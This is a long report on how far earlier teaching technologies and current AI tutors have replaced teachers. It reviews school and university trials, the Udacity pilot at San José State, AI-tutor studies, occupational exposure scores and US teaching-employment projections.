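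Families often turn to a virtual school because of problems such as illness or bullying. Matching on test scores cannot fully correct for that, so CREDO's figures may make the schools look somewhat worse than they are. But the mathematics gap is large, and 88 percent of the online charters had weaker growth in mathematics than the schools they were compared with.

Molnar, Miron and colleagues (2023) found in *Virtual Schools in the U.S. 2023* that full-time virtual schools continued to spread even though achievement still lagged and classes were still larger. In 2021, Education Week reported that these schools had 27 students per teacher, compared with 16 in traditional public schools. Virtual charter schools graduated 59.4 percent of their students and district-run virtual schools 66.7 percent, according to the National Education Policy Center (2023).

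Virtual charters cut both the number of teachers per student and nearly all contact between teachers and students, so their results can't be used to tell how much of the harm came from having fewer teachers and how much from studying alone at home. Pupils in Mexico also watched a screen for part of the day, but with a teacher in the room.

### University mathematics in a computer lab

Universities had more freedom to experiment because no law capped their class sizes. In 1997 Virginia Tech put about 500 computers in a former department store near campus and called it the Math Emporium. The university merged its 38 sections of linear algebra, which had about 1,500 students in total, into one. Students worked through online material and quizzes at the Emporium, while staff and student assistants walked around to help anyone who asked. The cost per student fell from $91 to $21.

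The National Center for Academic Transformation, a non-profit organisation led by Carol Twigg, promoted similar changes elsewhere. With money from the Pew Charitable Trusts, it helped 30 colleges redesign large introductory courses from 1999. It reported that costs fell by 37 percent on average, and that learning improved in 25 courses and held steady in the other five. The colleges mostly made these comparisons themselves, without assigning students at random, and they had a grant and a reputation at stake. Still, most reforms of university teaching could not show a saving that large with no visible harm.

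Much of the saving came from changing who did the work. A department might run fewer sections, or have undergraduate assistants answer questions that a lecturer used to answer. Rio Salado College in Arizona raised the number of online mathematics students per instructor from about 35 to 100 by adding a course assistant, after staff noticed that most of the students' questions had nothing to do with mathematics. This kind of unbundling is sensible, but it means the college needs about a third as many instructors for the same enrolment.

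Tenured professors didn't lose their jobs in these projects. Departments commonly kept the savings and spent them on other courses or on more students. Part-time lecturers and graduate assistants were the most exposed, since they taught many of the small sections that disappeared.

### San José State in 2013

In January 2013, San José State University in California announced a trial with Udacity, a start-up that made free online courses for huge audiences. The university's professors worked with the company to design courses in remedial mathematics, college algebra and elementary statistics. Students paid $150 per course for credit and had videos, exercises and online helpers instead of a class.

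In the spring, about half of the online statistics students passed, and pass rates were lower in the other two online courses. Campus students did better in all three. The online group included many students who had already failed remedial mathematics, as well as high-school pupils, some of whom had no reliable computer at home. This made the trial a harsh but realistic test, because the project was supposed to help these students. The university paused the trial in July. Pass rates rose sharply in the summer session, but about half of those students already had a degree. Udacity's founder, Sebastian Thrun, later told an interviewer that the company had "a lousy product", and Udacity turned to job training.

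Another experiment at the same university went well. In autumn 2012, engineering students watched videos from an MIT course on electric circuits at home, then solved problems in class with a San José State lecturer. About 91 percent passed, compared with roughly 60 percent in ordinary classes, and no lecturer lost work. Students were not randomly assigned here either, and an enthusiastic lecturer can raise a pass rate without videos.

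The philosophy department was asked to try something similar with *Justice*, a video course by the Harvard philosopher Michael Sandel. It refused and published an open letter to him in April 2013. The philosophers argued that they could already teach the subject, so the course solved no problem their students had. They feared that rich universities would keep their professors while public ones made do with recordings and an assistant, and that departments like theirs would eventually close. Sandel replied that he did not want his course to undermine colleagues elsewhere.

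The letter was partly a defence of jobs, though nothing bad had yet happened to anyone in the department. Its argument about two tiers of universities doesn't depend on the philosophers' motives, and the Udacity results a few months later gave it some support. A part-time lecturer on a one-term contract would have taken a much bigger risk than the philosophers did by turning down the same request.

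### Two randomised trials

The best evidence on whether universities can teach well with less staff time comes from experiments that assigned students to course formats by lottery. William Bowen, who had worked with Baumol on the cost of string quartets almost fifty years earlier, led one of them. *Interactive Learning Online at Public Universities* (Bowen, Chingos and colleagues, 2014) covered 605 students taking introductory statistics on six campuses. Half had ordinary classes for three or four hours a week. The others used an interactive Carnegie Mellon University course, which gave instant feedback on exercises, and met a lecturer for one hour a week.

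The students with the software had about the same pass rates, final exam scores and results on a standard test of statistics as the other group, and spent about a quarter less time on the course. Bowen and colleagues estimated that a university would save 36 to 57 percent on pay compared with teaching everyone in sections of 40. The saving was smaller, 19 percent, compared with big lectures and small discussion groups, because a big lecture is already cheap. These projections leave out the cost of developing the software, and no campus cut its staff to test them.

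In *Online education platforms scale college STEM instruction with equivalent learning outcomes at lower cost*, Chirikov, Semenova and colleagues (2020) randomly assigned 325 engineering students at three Russian universities to one of three versions of a course. Some attended lectures and discussion classes in person. Some watched online lectures from a leading university but attended discussion classes with their own lecturer. The rest took the whole course online.

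All three groups did about equally well in the final exam, though the fully online students were slightly less satisfied. The mixed version would save a university 15 to 19 percent per student, and the fully online version 79 to 81 percent. Most of the savings come from lecturers' pay. The discussion classes therefore account for most of the cost, and replacing only the lectures, as a video or an avatar does, saves comparatively little.

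Chirikov and colleagues proposed spending the savings on more places for engineering students at universities that struggle to find qualified staff. That would be an example of the productivity effect, if the ministry let the universities keep the money.

These students had completed at least a term of university, and those in Russia were in the second year of an engineering degree. Weaker students seem to do worse online. In *Virtual Classrooms*, Bettinger, Fox and colleagues (2017) studied DeVry University, a large American for-profit college that taught the same courses online and in person. Students who took a course online got lower grades in that course and in later ones, and were more likely to drop out. Equal exam scores among engineering students in Russia are therefore weak evidence about remedial mathematics students in San José.

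### Seventy years of teacher numbers

None of this is visible in the number of American schoolteachers. The National Center for Education Statistics, the US government's source for such counts, gives these figures for public schools:

| Year | Students (millions) | Teachers (millions) | Students per teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1955 | 30.7 | 1.14 | 26.9 |
| 1970 | 45.9 | 2.06 | 22.3 |
| 1980 | 40.9 | 2.18 | 18.7 |
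| 1990 | 41.2 | 2.40 | 17.2 |
| 2000 | 47.2 | 2.94 | 16.0 |
| 2010 | 49.5 | 3.10 | 16.0 |
| 2021 | 49.4 | 3.21 | 15.4 |

Between 1955 and 2021, schools bought televisions, then computers, then internet connections and tablets, and the number of teachers almost tripled. Rising enrolment explains only part of this increase. At the 1955 ratio of teachers to students, schools would have needed 1.84 million teachers in 2021, so nearly 1.4 million posts exist because schools now have more teachers per student. Schools added teachers even in the 1970s, when enrolment fell by five million.

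Schools hired more teachers per student mainly for reasons unrelated to technology. A 1975 federal law gave disabled children a right to suitable education, which requires many specialist teachers working with small groups. States also reduced class sizes, and high schools offered more subjects. The student-teacher ratio has fallen only slowly since 2000. Tight budgets after the 2008 recession are a simpler explanation for this than technology.

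The number of university teaching staff also grew, from under half a million in 1970 to about 1.5 million by 2020, though much of the growth was in part-time posts. Because a professor and a lecturer with one evening course each add one to the headcount, it can rise while secure jobs become scarcer.

### Did machines replace teachers where students were weakest?

Technology has sometimes replaced teachers, though not across the American school system as a whole, where schools mostly bought machines for teachers to use and cut no jobs as a result. Virtual charters have about 40 percent fewer teachers per student than conventional schools, Virginia Tech taught 38 sections' worth of students in one, and a Mexican TV-school class has one teacher instead of six to eight. People who are relaxed about AI often cite national totals as evidence that technology has never replaced teachers, but these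 cases are either too small to affect the American totals or outside the United States. The totals also don't show how many teachers schools would have hired without the technology.

On a harsher account, machines did replace teachers, but only where students had little power to object, and much of the record fits this. The US government appointed American Samoa's governor, so parents there had not voted for the man who brought in television. Miami-Dade put students in labs without asking them. No one proposed replacing Harvard's philosophy professors with videos from San José. In 2017, three-quarters of Mexico's TV-school students lived in areas of high or very high deprivation, compared with less than 30 percent of students in ordinary schools.

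But remote villages lack teachers as well as influence, and a government that cared deeply about them might still have chosen television. Separating the two explanations requires places where teachers were available and the students were poor. Mexico offers a partial test, because some TV-schools opened in and around towns that already had ordinary secondary schools. Fabregas and Navarro-Sola report that these TV-schools tended to be in marginalised districts. This gives some support to the harsher explanation, though a TV-school may still have been closer or had more room than the ordinary school.

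Students at virtual charters and Virginia Tech are harder to describe as powerless. Families choose virtual charters, and in 2015 the schools' students were 71 percent white and only 0.4 percent were still learning English, according to Education Week. Molnar and colleagues also found fewer poor and minority students in virtual schools than in ordinary ones.

Teacher shortages and cost savings explain more of the cases than lack of power does. Machines replaced teachers where no qualified teacher would come, as in rural Mexico, or where an employer could save money and no rule required a teacher, as in the online charters and the Emporium. Miami-Dade had a law limiting class sizes, but an exemption made it ineffective. Power did affect what happened afterward. Tenured philosophers were able to stop a video course by writing a letter. Parents in Miami got better information, but their children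 stayed in the labs.

### What is different about AI

Each of these technologies did only part of a teacher's job, and people did the rest. Television lessons could explain fractions to a whole country but couldn't answer students' questions. In a TV-school, the monitor teacher answers questions, leads discussion and marks work. Florida's online teachers spent their days on the phone with students, and the Emporium needed staff present to help anyone who got stuck. An AI tutor can do much of this remaining work. It answers questions in ordinary language at any hour, in any subject, and can comment on both essays and sums. The expensive part of the Russian courses was the discussion class, which is more like what a language model does than what a video does.

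Older teaching software could respond to students, but only within narrow limits. The National Academies summarise trials in which well-run programs raised scores by 0.2 to 0.4 standard deviations, while others achieved little or nothing. Human tutoring, one-on-one or in small groups, typically raises scores by about 0.37. So the best software was about as effective as tutoring even before chatbots, particularly in mathematics, yet tutors went on working. According to the National Academies, the programs were often clunky and dull, and many teachers had too little training to use them well. Language models may fix the clunkiness, but only trials of AI tutors can show whether students learn more from them.

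Teaching technology has also become cheaper to adopt. American Samoa had to build a studio, which cost a lot per child because there were so few children, and Virginia Tech needed a building. A single school can now rent an AI tutor for a few dollars per student, so a head teacher can make a decision that once required a ministry. The school also gets updates without any effort, whereas a Samoan classroom television from 1964 was no better at teaching in 1980.

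Some lessons from earlier teaching technologies apply however capable the machine is. Students left alone with good material often don't use it, and those who struggle are usually the ones who were already behind. An AI tutor can remind students to work, but they can still close the window. Mexico's TV schools got their results with a teacher in every room, so whether those results support the case for AI schools depends on how many adults the AI schools employ and what those adults do. *This School Will Have Artificial Intelligence Teach Kids (With Some Human Help)* (Schultz, 2025) reports that Unbound Academy, an online charter school in Arizona, planned one guide for every 33 students. That is close to the ratio in the virtual charters of 2015 and well above the size of a typical TV-school class.

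These projects rarely involved dismissals, so layoff notices are a poor warning sign for worried teachers. Teaching work mostly disappeared when a school met new demand without hiring, as in Miami, or when a department stopped offering sections to people on short contracts. Schultz notes that some American schools have for years used online courses with a facilitator to cover vacancies they couldn't fill. Such arrangements can last. Mexico turned to television because it couldn't find enough teachers for its villages, and more than fifty years later a fifth of its lower secondary students still attend a TV-school.

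## How well AI teaches without a teacher

A school can defend replacing teachers with AI only if pupils keep learning about as much as before, so test results give teachers some protection. That protection is limited, because a university short of money may accept slightly worse results for a large saving, and a school with a vacancy may accept any AI teaching that is better than having no teacher.

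To test whether AI can do a teacher's job, researchers have to compare students who learn from AI alone with students who learn the same material from a teacher. Many trials that people cite as proof that it can don't make this comparison. Most trials instead give AI to students who keep their teacher, or compare it with a textbook, older software or no help at all. A good result in such a trial is a reason to buy the software, but it doesn't show what would happen if the teacher left.

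### Two physics lessons at Harvard

The best-known test of replacing human teaching with AI took place in a Harvard physics course for life-science students in autumn 2023. Harvard Gazette's *Professor tailored AI tutor to physics course. Engagement doubled* (2024) reports that 194 students took part. In the first week, half went to class while the others worked through a parallel lesson at home with an AI tutor. The groups swapped the following week.

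The class was a demanding comparison because students solved problems together while the lecturer gave feedback, a method known as active learning that the course had refined over many years. On the test after each lesson, students averaged 4.4 points with the AI tutor and 3.6 in class. Scientific American's *Alpha School wants AI to teach a billion kids. Should it?* reports the result, published in 2025, as a median learning gain more than twice as high with the AI tutor. The students must have started at around 2.8 points, so a difference of only 0.8 points was enough to double the gain.

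For those two lessons, the AI replaced the lecturer in front of the students, but the lecturer, Gregory Kestin, had already done much of the teaching. According to The Hechinger Report, he gave the tutor the correct solutions and the feedback notes he planned to use in class. He also told it to keep its answers short, reveal one step at a time and encourage students to try a problem first. Staff scheduled the home sessions and supervised them over Zoom. A university that copied this would still need an expert to prepare each course, though perhaps only once for many groups of students.

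Kestin and his co-author Kelly Miller don't want AI to replace teachers. Kestin would use the tutor to introduce a topic before class, and thinks it is much worse at work that requires knowing the student. Both teach for a living, but Kestin also built the tutor, so he has an interest in protecting teachers' jobs and in promoting the tutor.

Kestin also warned Scientific American about "brittle knowledge". Students who learn and sit tests under similar conditions can do well on those tests and still be unable to use what they learned elsewhere. *A systematic review of AI-driven intelligent tutoring systems (ITS) in K-12 education* (Létourneau, Deslandes Martineau and colleagues, 2025) includes an experiment in which 82 American ninth-graders learned about linear graphs on paper or with tutoring software. The two methods worked about equally well, but the pupils' average gain was 0.18 when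 the test had the same format as their practice and only 0.10 when it didn't.

### Twenty-eight school studies

Létourneau and colleagues reviewed 28 studies of intelligent tutoring systems, with 4,597 pupils in total. These programs track what each pupil gets right and adjust the exercises and hints. The team expected versions built on chatbots to emerge soon, so its results mostly concern older technology.

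Eight of the studies compared the software with ordinary teaching, and seven favoured the software. That looks like good evidence for replacement, but several of the eight tested something else:

- In a Hungarian study and an American one, pupils used the software on top of their classroom lessons, so it supported the teacher.
- A Slovenian study had no control group and compared 58 pupils with national test results from earlier years.
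- In an American writing study, only nine pupils in the control group took both final tests.

In a Chinese study, pupils who learned Pythagoras' theorem from software gained 9.4 points over three days, against 1.8 for those with a teacher, but the main author had ties to the company that made the software. A study in Taiwan found a more believable difference. After 160 pupils spent seven weeks learning basic computer skills, those taught by software scored 68.9 and those taught by a teacher scored 64.6.

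The software did less well when compared with tutoring programs that didn't use AI. Most of those comparisons found no significant difference, and Scientific American calls the advantage negligible. A school that couldn't replace its teachers with ordinary practice software had little reason to try again with this older kind of AI.

Létourneau and colleagues reviewed 28 studies and concluded that AI software should supplement teachers rather than replace them. Half of the studies lasted less than a week, and pupils may work harder at first because the software is new.

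Larger summaries of the research are not necessarily more reliable. *39 meta-analyses, 39 positive findings* (Barshay, 2026) reports on an audit of meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies. All 39 found that AI helped, but the audit found serious flaws that peer review had missed.

### Where AI has done as well as a person

In a more careful search, Stanford SCALE's *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12* (Walker, Fesler and colleagues, 2026) found strong evidence of cause and effect in 52 of the 1,686 papers in its collection. Going by its descriptions, none of the 52 compares a class that learns from a teacher with a class that learns from AI alone. The Harvard trial, which made that comparison, is not among them.

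Some of the 52 do test AI as a replacement for one part of teaching, commenting on students' work. In Germany, 391 pupils got comments on their English essays from either a teacher or GPT-4, and the two groups' revisions and later writing were about equally good. In an American study of 197 college students, feedback from GPT-5 led to the same learning gains as an educator's. In a Brazilian trial of about 19,000 pupils, automated feedback improved essays, and adding human graders improved them no further. These results give people who mark by the hour more reason to worry about their jobs than they give teachers, who also do other work.

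Medical schools have tested replacement more directly. *Real-Time Intelligent Coaching Versus Human Expert Instruction in Surgical Skills Training* covers three randomised trials with 281 participants who had no surgical experience. In one trial, students did about equally well with an AI tutor and a human expert, and in another they did better with the AI. Surgical practice suits software because a program can measure a student's movements directly, which it can't do with a pupil's understanding of a poem.

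Students who use a chatbot without a teacher's guidance get mixed results. In a study of about 1,000 Turkish high-school pupils who practised mathematics with GPT-4, an ordinary chatbot improved their practice marks but lowered their scores by 17 percent in an exam taken without it. A version that gave hints instead of answers largely avoided this harm. In other studies, American college students who used ordinary chatbots to learn unfamiliar material later did better when working without them. Walker and colleagues suggest that AI helps more when students ask it for explanations than when they ask it to do the work.

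### AI with a teacher or tutor still in charge

In *What the research shows about generative AI in tutoring*, Burns (2026) reviewed four randomised trials for the Brookings Institution, an American think tank. Students learned more with AI in all four, but the AI worked alongside people in all except the Harvard trial.

Burns concludes that a combination of AI and human teachers seems to work best. That may well be true, but these trials can't show it, because none compared AI plus a teacher against AI alone. We therefore don't know how much the teacher contributed, which is a problem both for people who want to keep teachers and for those who want to replace them.

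One of the four studies, *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025), came close to testing replacement. Google and Eedi, a British mathematics platform, ran it with 165 pupils aged 13 to 15. Pupils who made a mistake got either a pre-written hint or an online chat. In some chats a human tutor wrote the messages, while in others Google's LearnLM model drafted them and a tutor checked each one before sending it.

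Pupils answered the first question on the next topic correctly 66.2 percent of the time after a chat with LearnLM, compared with 60.7 percent after help from a human tutor and 56.2 percent after a hint. LearnLM's advantage over human tutors likely lies between -1.4 and 12.4 percentage points, so it may not have been better, but it was probably not much worse. The tutors approved 76.4 percent of LearnLM's drafts with almost no changes and found five factual errors in 3,617 messages.

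Tutors most often edited LearnLM's drafts because of pacing. LearnLM tended to keep asking questions after a pupil had understood, and the tutors stepped in before the pupil gave up. No group received unedited messages, so nobody knows how much those edits mattered.

AI that supports tutors, as LearnLM did in this trial, can also eliminate jobs. Of the tutors, 82.4 percent chose help with several pupils at once as its most useful feature. If each tutor can manage twice as many chats, a company needs half as many tutors for the same number of pupils, even if a person checks every message.

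Tutor CoPilot, which suggests replies for human tutors to use during online mathematics lessons, is a clearer case of support. J-PAL's *Human-AI Cooperation to Improve Tutoring in the United States* describes a trial with 783 tutors and 1,013 pupils. With the program, 66 percent of pupils passed the short test at the end of a lesson, compared with 62 percent without it. Among pupils of lower-rated tutors, 65 percent passed with the program and 56 percent without it.

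In Turkey, similar help had the opposite effect on weaker teachers. *Teachers save time with AI. Their students may pay the price* (Barshay, 2026) reports on a trial in a private school chain with 193 teachers and more than 2,800 pupils. For ten weeks in spring 2025, teachers in half of the trial had a ChatGPT-based assistant, which they mostly used to write lecture notes, assignments and exams. Their pupils found the classes less interesting, enjoyable and important, although nobody had told them about the AI.

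Average exam scores didn't change overall, but they fell among pupils whose teachers had been weaker to begin with. Alp Sungu, who led the study, suspects that these teachers used the material unchanged while stronger ones revised it, though the researchers didn't watch any lessons. His explanation would fit the American result, because Tutor CoPilot suggested one reply at a time and the tutor still had to run the conversation. The Turkish teachers in the control group could use other AI tools, so the trial doesn't compare teaching with AI to teaching without it.

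None of this tests replacing teachers with AI, but it weakens the idea that a school can keep its teachers and hand their preparation to AI without pupils noticing.

### Getting students to use it

An AI tutor can't help students who don't use it. Chalkbeat describes a two-year trial at 18 middle schools in Tennessee, where researchers assigned struggling pupils to work in school hours on Khan Academy. Its AI tutor, Khanmigo, was available throughout, but students used it on only about a third of the days. Many sent it off-topic messages or tried to get it to give them the answers.

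By the second year, pupils using Khan Academy were improving faster in mathematics than the comparison group. That group had used other programs and been in small classes with a teacher, so the trial partly tests replacing teachers with software, and the result favours the software. But it can't show whether the small classes or the other programs were less effective, and the researchers don't think the gains came from the AI.

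Some of the same researchers then built a tutor that was harder to ignore because it appeared whenever a pupil made a mistake. Some pupils also had to get three questions in a row right before moving on. FutureEd's *Students Slow Down, Learn More With an AI Tutor* reports that more than 6,000 pupils used one of four versions of the software for a single 50-minute session. A week later, those with both the tutor and the three-question rule scored about 3 points higher than those with ordinary software, and the gain was mainly on the easiest questions. Because the trial compared the tutor with software without AI, it did not test whether AI can replace teachers.

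Usage is often far lower outside such trials. *AI Tutoring is Not a Monolith*, an August 2026 briefing from Stanford's National Student Support Accelerator, cites a study of 181,000 students with access to a mathematics program. Only 5 percent used it for the recommended 30 minutes a week, and 41 percent never logged on. Differences between teachers, schools and districts explained more than half of the variation in use.

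That suggests adults matter, but an adult who only encourages pupils may not be enough. In the two reading trials where human tutors got pupils to use AI tutors for a few more minutes a week, reading did not improve. The 355 pupils were all in grades 1 to 5, according to The 74's *Even With Human Help, Kids Need Motivation to Use AI Tutors*, so the result may not apply to teenagers.

The briefing rates human tutoring as highly effective but lists the effectiveness of AI-only tutoring as "unknown". The National Student Support Accelerator promotes human tutoring and gives badges to companies that provide it, but "unknown" is a fair description given this evidence.

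### How old the models are

Trials take so long to run and publish that they usually describe models nobody would choose today.

| Trial | AI | What it did | Tests replacement? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harvard physics, 2023 | OpenAI GPT model | Taught two prepared lessons | Yes, briefly |
| German essay feedback | GPT-4 | Commented on drafts | For feedback only |
| American college feedback | GPT-5 | Commented on students' work | For feedback only |
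| American online tutoring, 2024 | Tutor CoPilot | Advised human tutors | No |
| Turkish schools, 2025 | GPT-4o | Wrote material for teachers | No |
| British mathematics chats, 2025 | LearnLM | Drafted messages for tutors to check | Nearly |
| Tennessee, two years | Khanmigo | Answered questions inside practice software | Partly |

The OpenAI models named in the Stanford review range from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5, and a few of its older studies tested software that predates ChatGPT. OpenAI has since released GPT-6.2 and Google has released Gemini 4, both much better at mathematics and long tasks than anything in the table. A poor result with GPT-3.5 is therefore weak evidence about an AI tutor a school might buy now.

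Better models won't necessarily teach much better, though. LearnLM already made almost no factual errors in school mathematics. Its main faults were that it didn't detect when pupils lost patience and had no record of earlier chats with them. A newer model with a memory could well improve on both. It is less clear that a more capable model would get bored pupils to open the program.

### What a test score misses

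Schools also need students to turn up. One in five American students is chronically absent, according to Scientific American. The Stanford briefing reports that pupils in Washington, D.C., were 7 percent less likely to be absent on days they had a session with a human tutor. None of the trials in the table shows whether students would attend school as often if software taught them.

Short trials also don't show whether students would finish a course. The Harvard students had two scheduled lessons with someone watching, so they had little opportunity to give up. Students who took whole courses online at DeVry were more likely to drop out.

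Safeguarding, the work of keeping children safe, is even harder to measure with a test. A teacher may notice that a child is hungry or has unexplained bruises, and in many countries must report suspected abuse. Google and Eedi found no harmful messages among LearnLM's drafts, but a human tutor was there to stop any. The Stanford briefing also raises concerns about privacy and about children becoming emotionally attached to AI.

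Walker and colleagues found no evidence yet on whether AI tools produce lasting gains in learning. In several studies, researchers retested students after about a week. In another, Brazilian students who had prepared a presentation with ChatGPT remembered less after 45 days than those who had used other resources. Short trials can also make software look worse than it is. In a large American trial of an older algebra program, high-school pupils gained only in the second year. Chatbots haven't existed long enough for researchers to measure their effect on adult wages, as they did for Mexico's TV-schools, which had existed for decades.

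### Compared with which teacher?

Carl Hendrick, who develops AI teaching at Alpha School, argues that critics compare software with a good teacher, whom many children don't have. He says teaching often varies more within a school than between schools. He has an obvious interest in the argument, and Alpha's own test scores may reflect which families choose it. But he is right that teaching varies. In the Tutor CoPilot trial, when tutors worked without AI, pupils of lower-rated tutors were noticeably less likely to pass than pupils of higher-rated ones.

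An AI tutor could therefore be worse than the average teacher and still be better than the teacher a particular pupil would otherwise get. When a teaching post is vacant, the alternative may be a substitute who doesn't know the subject. The Harvard result is more striking because the software did well against teaching that was already very good.

But software also gives pupils unequal results, because those who never log on learn nothing from it. Gerald LeTendre, an education researcher at Pennsylvania State University, told Scientific American that no research shows AI tutoring alone can provide everything students get from a classroom. AI can also help weak teachers instead of replacing them. Tutor CoPilot brought pupils of lower-rated tutors up to roughly the average, for about $20 per tutor a year in computing costs. An employer that wants better teaching has good reason to try that first,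 but it wouldn't reduce spending on salaries.

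## Which teaching jobs are exposed, and where cuts have been recorded

Trials of AI teaching cover only a few subjects, and most last a few weeks. To compare whole occupations, economists estimate exposure, the share of an occupation's tasks that AI could do or speed up. In teaching, high exposure has so far been a poor guide to job losses, though newspapers often treat it as a forecast of them. Lecturers get the highest scores, but most documented losses have been among people who mark tests, write exercises or work for homework-help companies.

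### How a task list becomes a score

Most exposure scores start from O*NET, a US government database that divides about 1,000 occupations into some 19,000 tasks. Researchers rate every task and average the ratings for each occupation. Tyna Eloundou and three colleagues introduced the best-known scale in 2023. A task gets 1 if a language model alone could at least halve the time it takes, 0.5 if the model would need extra software to do that, and 0 otherwise.

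In March 2026 Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, published a stricter measure called observed exposure. Anthropic counts a task only if a language model could in theory speed it up and people already use Claude for it often enough at work. The task counts fully if the AI does it alone and half if a person works on it with the AI. Anthropic then weights each task by its share of working time.

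Suppose a lecturer has four tasks, with invented times and ratings:

| Task | Share of time | Theoretical rating | Use of AI so far | Observed rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marking | 25% | 1 | AI does it alone | 1 |
| Preparing materials | 20% | 1 | Lecturer works with AI | 0.5 |
| Leading classes | 35% | 0.5 | Too little to count | 0 |
| Supervising research students | 20% | 0 | None | 0 |

Multiplying each rating by its share of time and adding the results gives a theoretical exposure of 0.625 and an observed exposure of 0.35. Neither number measures how many lecturers the university needs, because that depends on whether it uses the saved time to give the lecturer more classes.

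These averages also leave out how tasks depend on each other. A teacher who marks thirty essays learns which point the class has missed, so she may plan a worse lesson if software does the marking.

### The rankings of 2023

The ranking that alarmed many academics was based on the abilities each job requires instead of its tasks. In *How will Language Modelers like ChatGPT Affect Occupations and Industries?*, Felten, Raj and Seamans (2023) used the 52 abilities in O*NET's job descriptions, such as oral expression and inductive reasoning. People in an online survey had rated how closely each ability relates to what language models do. An occupation scored high if it relied heavily on closely related abilities.

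Telemarketers ranked as the most exposed occupation, but 14 of the top 20 were college teachers, led by teachers of English literature, foreign languages, history and law. An earlier version of the ranking gave equal weight to ten kinds of AI, including image recognition and game playing, and history teachers were the only college teachers in its top 20.

College teachers' fourteen places out of twenty look worse than they are, because the US job classification lists college teachers separately by subject, so what is largely one job can fill much of the list. The method also gives a high score to any job that consists of talking, reading and writing, whether or not AI can run a seminar. Felten and colleagues chose the word "exposure" because it leaves open whether AI replaces people or helps them.

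Ten years earlier, lecturers had seemed to face almost no risk. Slides from the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago compare newer scores with an older, widely quoted estimate of the risk that computers would take over each occupation. The older estimate put the risk for economics lecturers at 3.2 percent. Their work had hardly changed by 2023, but researchers were now considering machines that could write.

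### Scores from real conversations

Newer measures use records of what people ask AI to do. In *Working with AI*, Tomlinson, Jaffe and colleagues (2025) analysed 200,000 conversations with Microsoft's Copilot chatbot from January to September 2024. They matched each conversation to work activities, such as explaining technical details. An activity counted towards an occupation's score if it came up often enough, and counted for more if Copilot usually completed the task and could handle a large part of the activity.

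College teachers scored 0.31, compared with 0.38 for media and communication workers, the highest group. The group that includes private tutors scored 0.23, the one that includes classroom assistants 0.19, and schoolteachers 0.18. Home health aides and nursing assistants scored 0.04, near the bottom. The ranking is more informative than the scores themselves, because Tomlinson and colleagues found that the scores depend strongly on the threshold they set for "often enough".

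Most of these Copilot users weren't lecturers. When a plumber asks Copilot to explain a tax rule, the exchange raises the scores of occupations that involve explaining things. Counting such exchanges makes some sense, since people who learn from a chatbot may stop paying someone to teach them. But the scores also include questions from people who, like this plumber, would never have enrolled in a course on the subject.

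Schoolteachers score lower on AI exposure than many office workers because, according to Anthropic, AI can grade homework but can't manage a classroom. That is less reassuring for tutors and lecturers who teach entirely online.

In August 2026 the US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) published an official measure of occupations' exposure to AI that combines five sources, including Microsoft's and Anthropic's. BLS's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) exposure categories* explains that the bureau ranks every occupation within each source, takes the median rank from the three theoretical sources and from the two based on actual use, and then sorts occupations into four groups, from low to very high exposure. BLS warns that the categories are not forecasts of employment or estimates of how many workers AI will replace. The measure is also partly out of date, because the three theoretical sources are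 based on AI no more capable than the models of mid-2023.

Different methods can give very different results for the same job. *Kindergarten or Elementary School Teacher*, from the careers website CareerFitter, cites a 2025 International Labour Organization index that rates primary teachers "not exposed". They score 0.31 on the Eloundou scale, slightly below the median occupation's 0.36. CareerFitter itself estimates that about 45 percent of the job is replaceable within ten years.

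### Bank tellers and nursing lecturers

Exposed occupations can grow. Tomlinson and colleagues give the example of bank tellers, whose main task was handling cash. Cash machines took over much of that work, but the number of tellers rose because branches became cheaper to run and banks opened more of them. Tellers spent more of their time dealing with customers.

A school district can't copy this easily, because making lessons cheaper doesn't increase the number of children to teach. It didn't last for the banks either, and teller numbers have since fallen as customers moved to banking on their phones and stopped visiting branches.

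Lecturers in health subjects such as nursing have an exposure to AI of 39 percent, compared with 31 percent for primary teachers, according to Singulariki, an unofficial compilation of US job data. Yet the official projections for 2024 to 2034 had jobs for health lecturers growing by 17.3 percent and jobs for primary teachers shrinking by 2 percent. An ageing population needs more nurses, and therefore more people to train them. That demand matters far more to health lecturers' job prospects than the eight-point difference in exposure.

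### Official job figures

Official projections for teaching are mildly reassuring because they show little change. BLS's *High School Teachers* puts the number of high-school teachers at 1,087,500 in 2025 and projects 2,500 fewer by 2035. BLS also projects little or no change for kindergarten and primary teachers.

| Occupation | Jobs | Projected change |
|---|---|---|
| High-school teachers | 1,087,500 | −2,500 jobs, 2025–35 |
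| Primary teachers | 1,393,310 | −0.4%, 2025–35 |
| Health lecturers | 229,720 | +17.3%, 2024–34 |
| College teaching assistants | 155,010 | +3.1%, 2024–34 |
| Tutors | 195,100 | +1%, 2023–33 |

Job prospects for other lecturers vary by subject. O*NET OnLine's *Browse by Industry* lists projected growth for 2025 to 2035 as faster than average for business lecturers and slower than average for those in art, drama and music. For education and library jobs as a whole, which include classroom assistants, BLS projected growth of 0.6 percent from 2024 to 2034, compared with 3.1 percent for all occupations.

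In *Tutors* (August 2024), BLS predicted that generative AI would "somewhat reduce the need for tutors" because software can do many of their regular tasks. BLS has not named AI as a reason for weaker employment in any other teaching group. Singulariki's later count of 174,660 tutoring jobs is about 20,000 below the earlier count, probably because it leaves out self-employed tutors rather than because jobs were lost. Self-employed people held 11 percent of tutoring jobs in 2023, and removing them from the earlier count leaves almost exactly the later one.

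BLS deliberately includes little effect from AI in these projections. Its *Artificial Intelligence (AI) impacts on employment projections* explains that the bureau assumes technology will advance about as fast as it has in the past, and adjusts for AI only where the evidence is convincing. Most of these adjustments are in computing, media, business administration and law. So a projection of no change for high-school teachers doesn't show that AI can't do their work.

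The net figure also doesn't show how many teachers schools hire. BLS expects about 63,500 openings for high-school teachers every year, mostly to replace people who leave. If schools left one in ten of those openings unfilled, attrition alone would reduce the workforce by about 63,500 teachers in ten years, or nearly 6 percent.

Slower hiring is also the only sign of AI's effect that Anthropic found in US employment data. Unemployment among workers in the most exposed occupations had not risen noticeably since late 2022. But people aged 22 to 25 were 14 percent less likely to start a new job in those occupations than in 2022, a difference that was barely statistically significant. Most of these occupations are outside teaching, and computer programmers are the most exposed.

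### Enrolment, budgets and AI

Teachers are about to lose jobs because of falling enrolment, a cause that predates AI. The number of Americans finishing high school will fall about 13 percent, from a peak of 3.86 million in 2025 to 3.37 million by 2041, according to a forecast in Stacker's *Fastest-growing jobs in education*. BLS names enrolment and state and local budgets as the main influences on high-school teachers' jobs, and doesn't mention AI.

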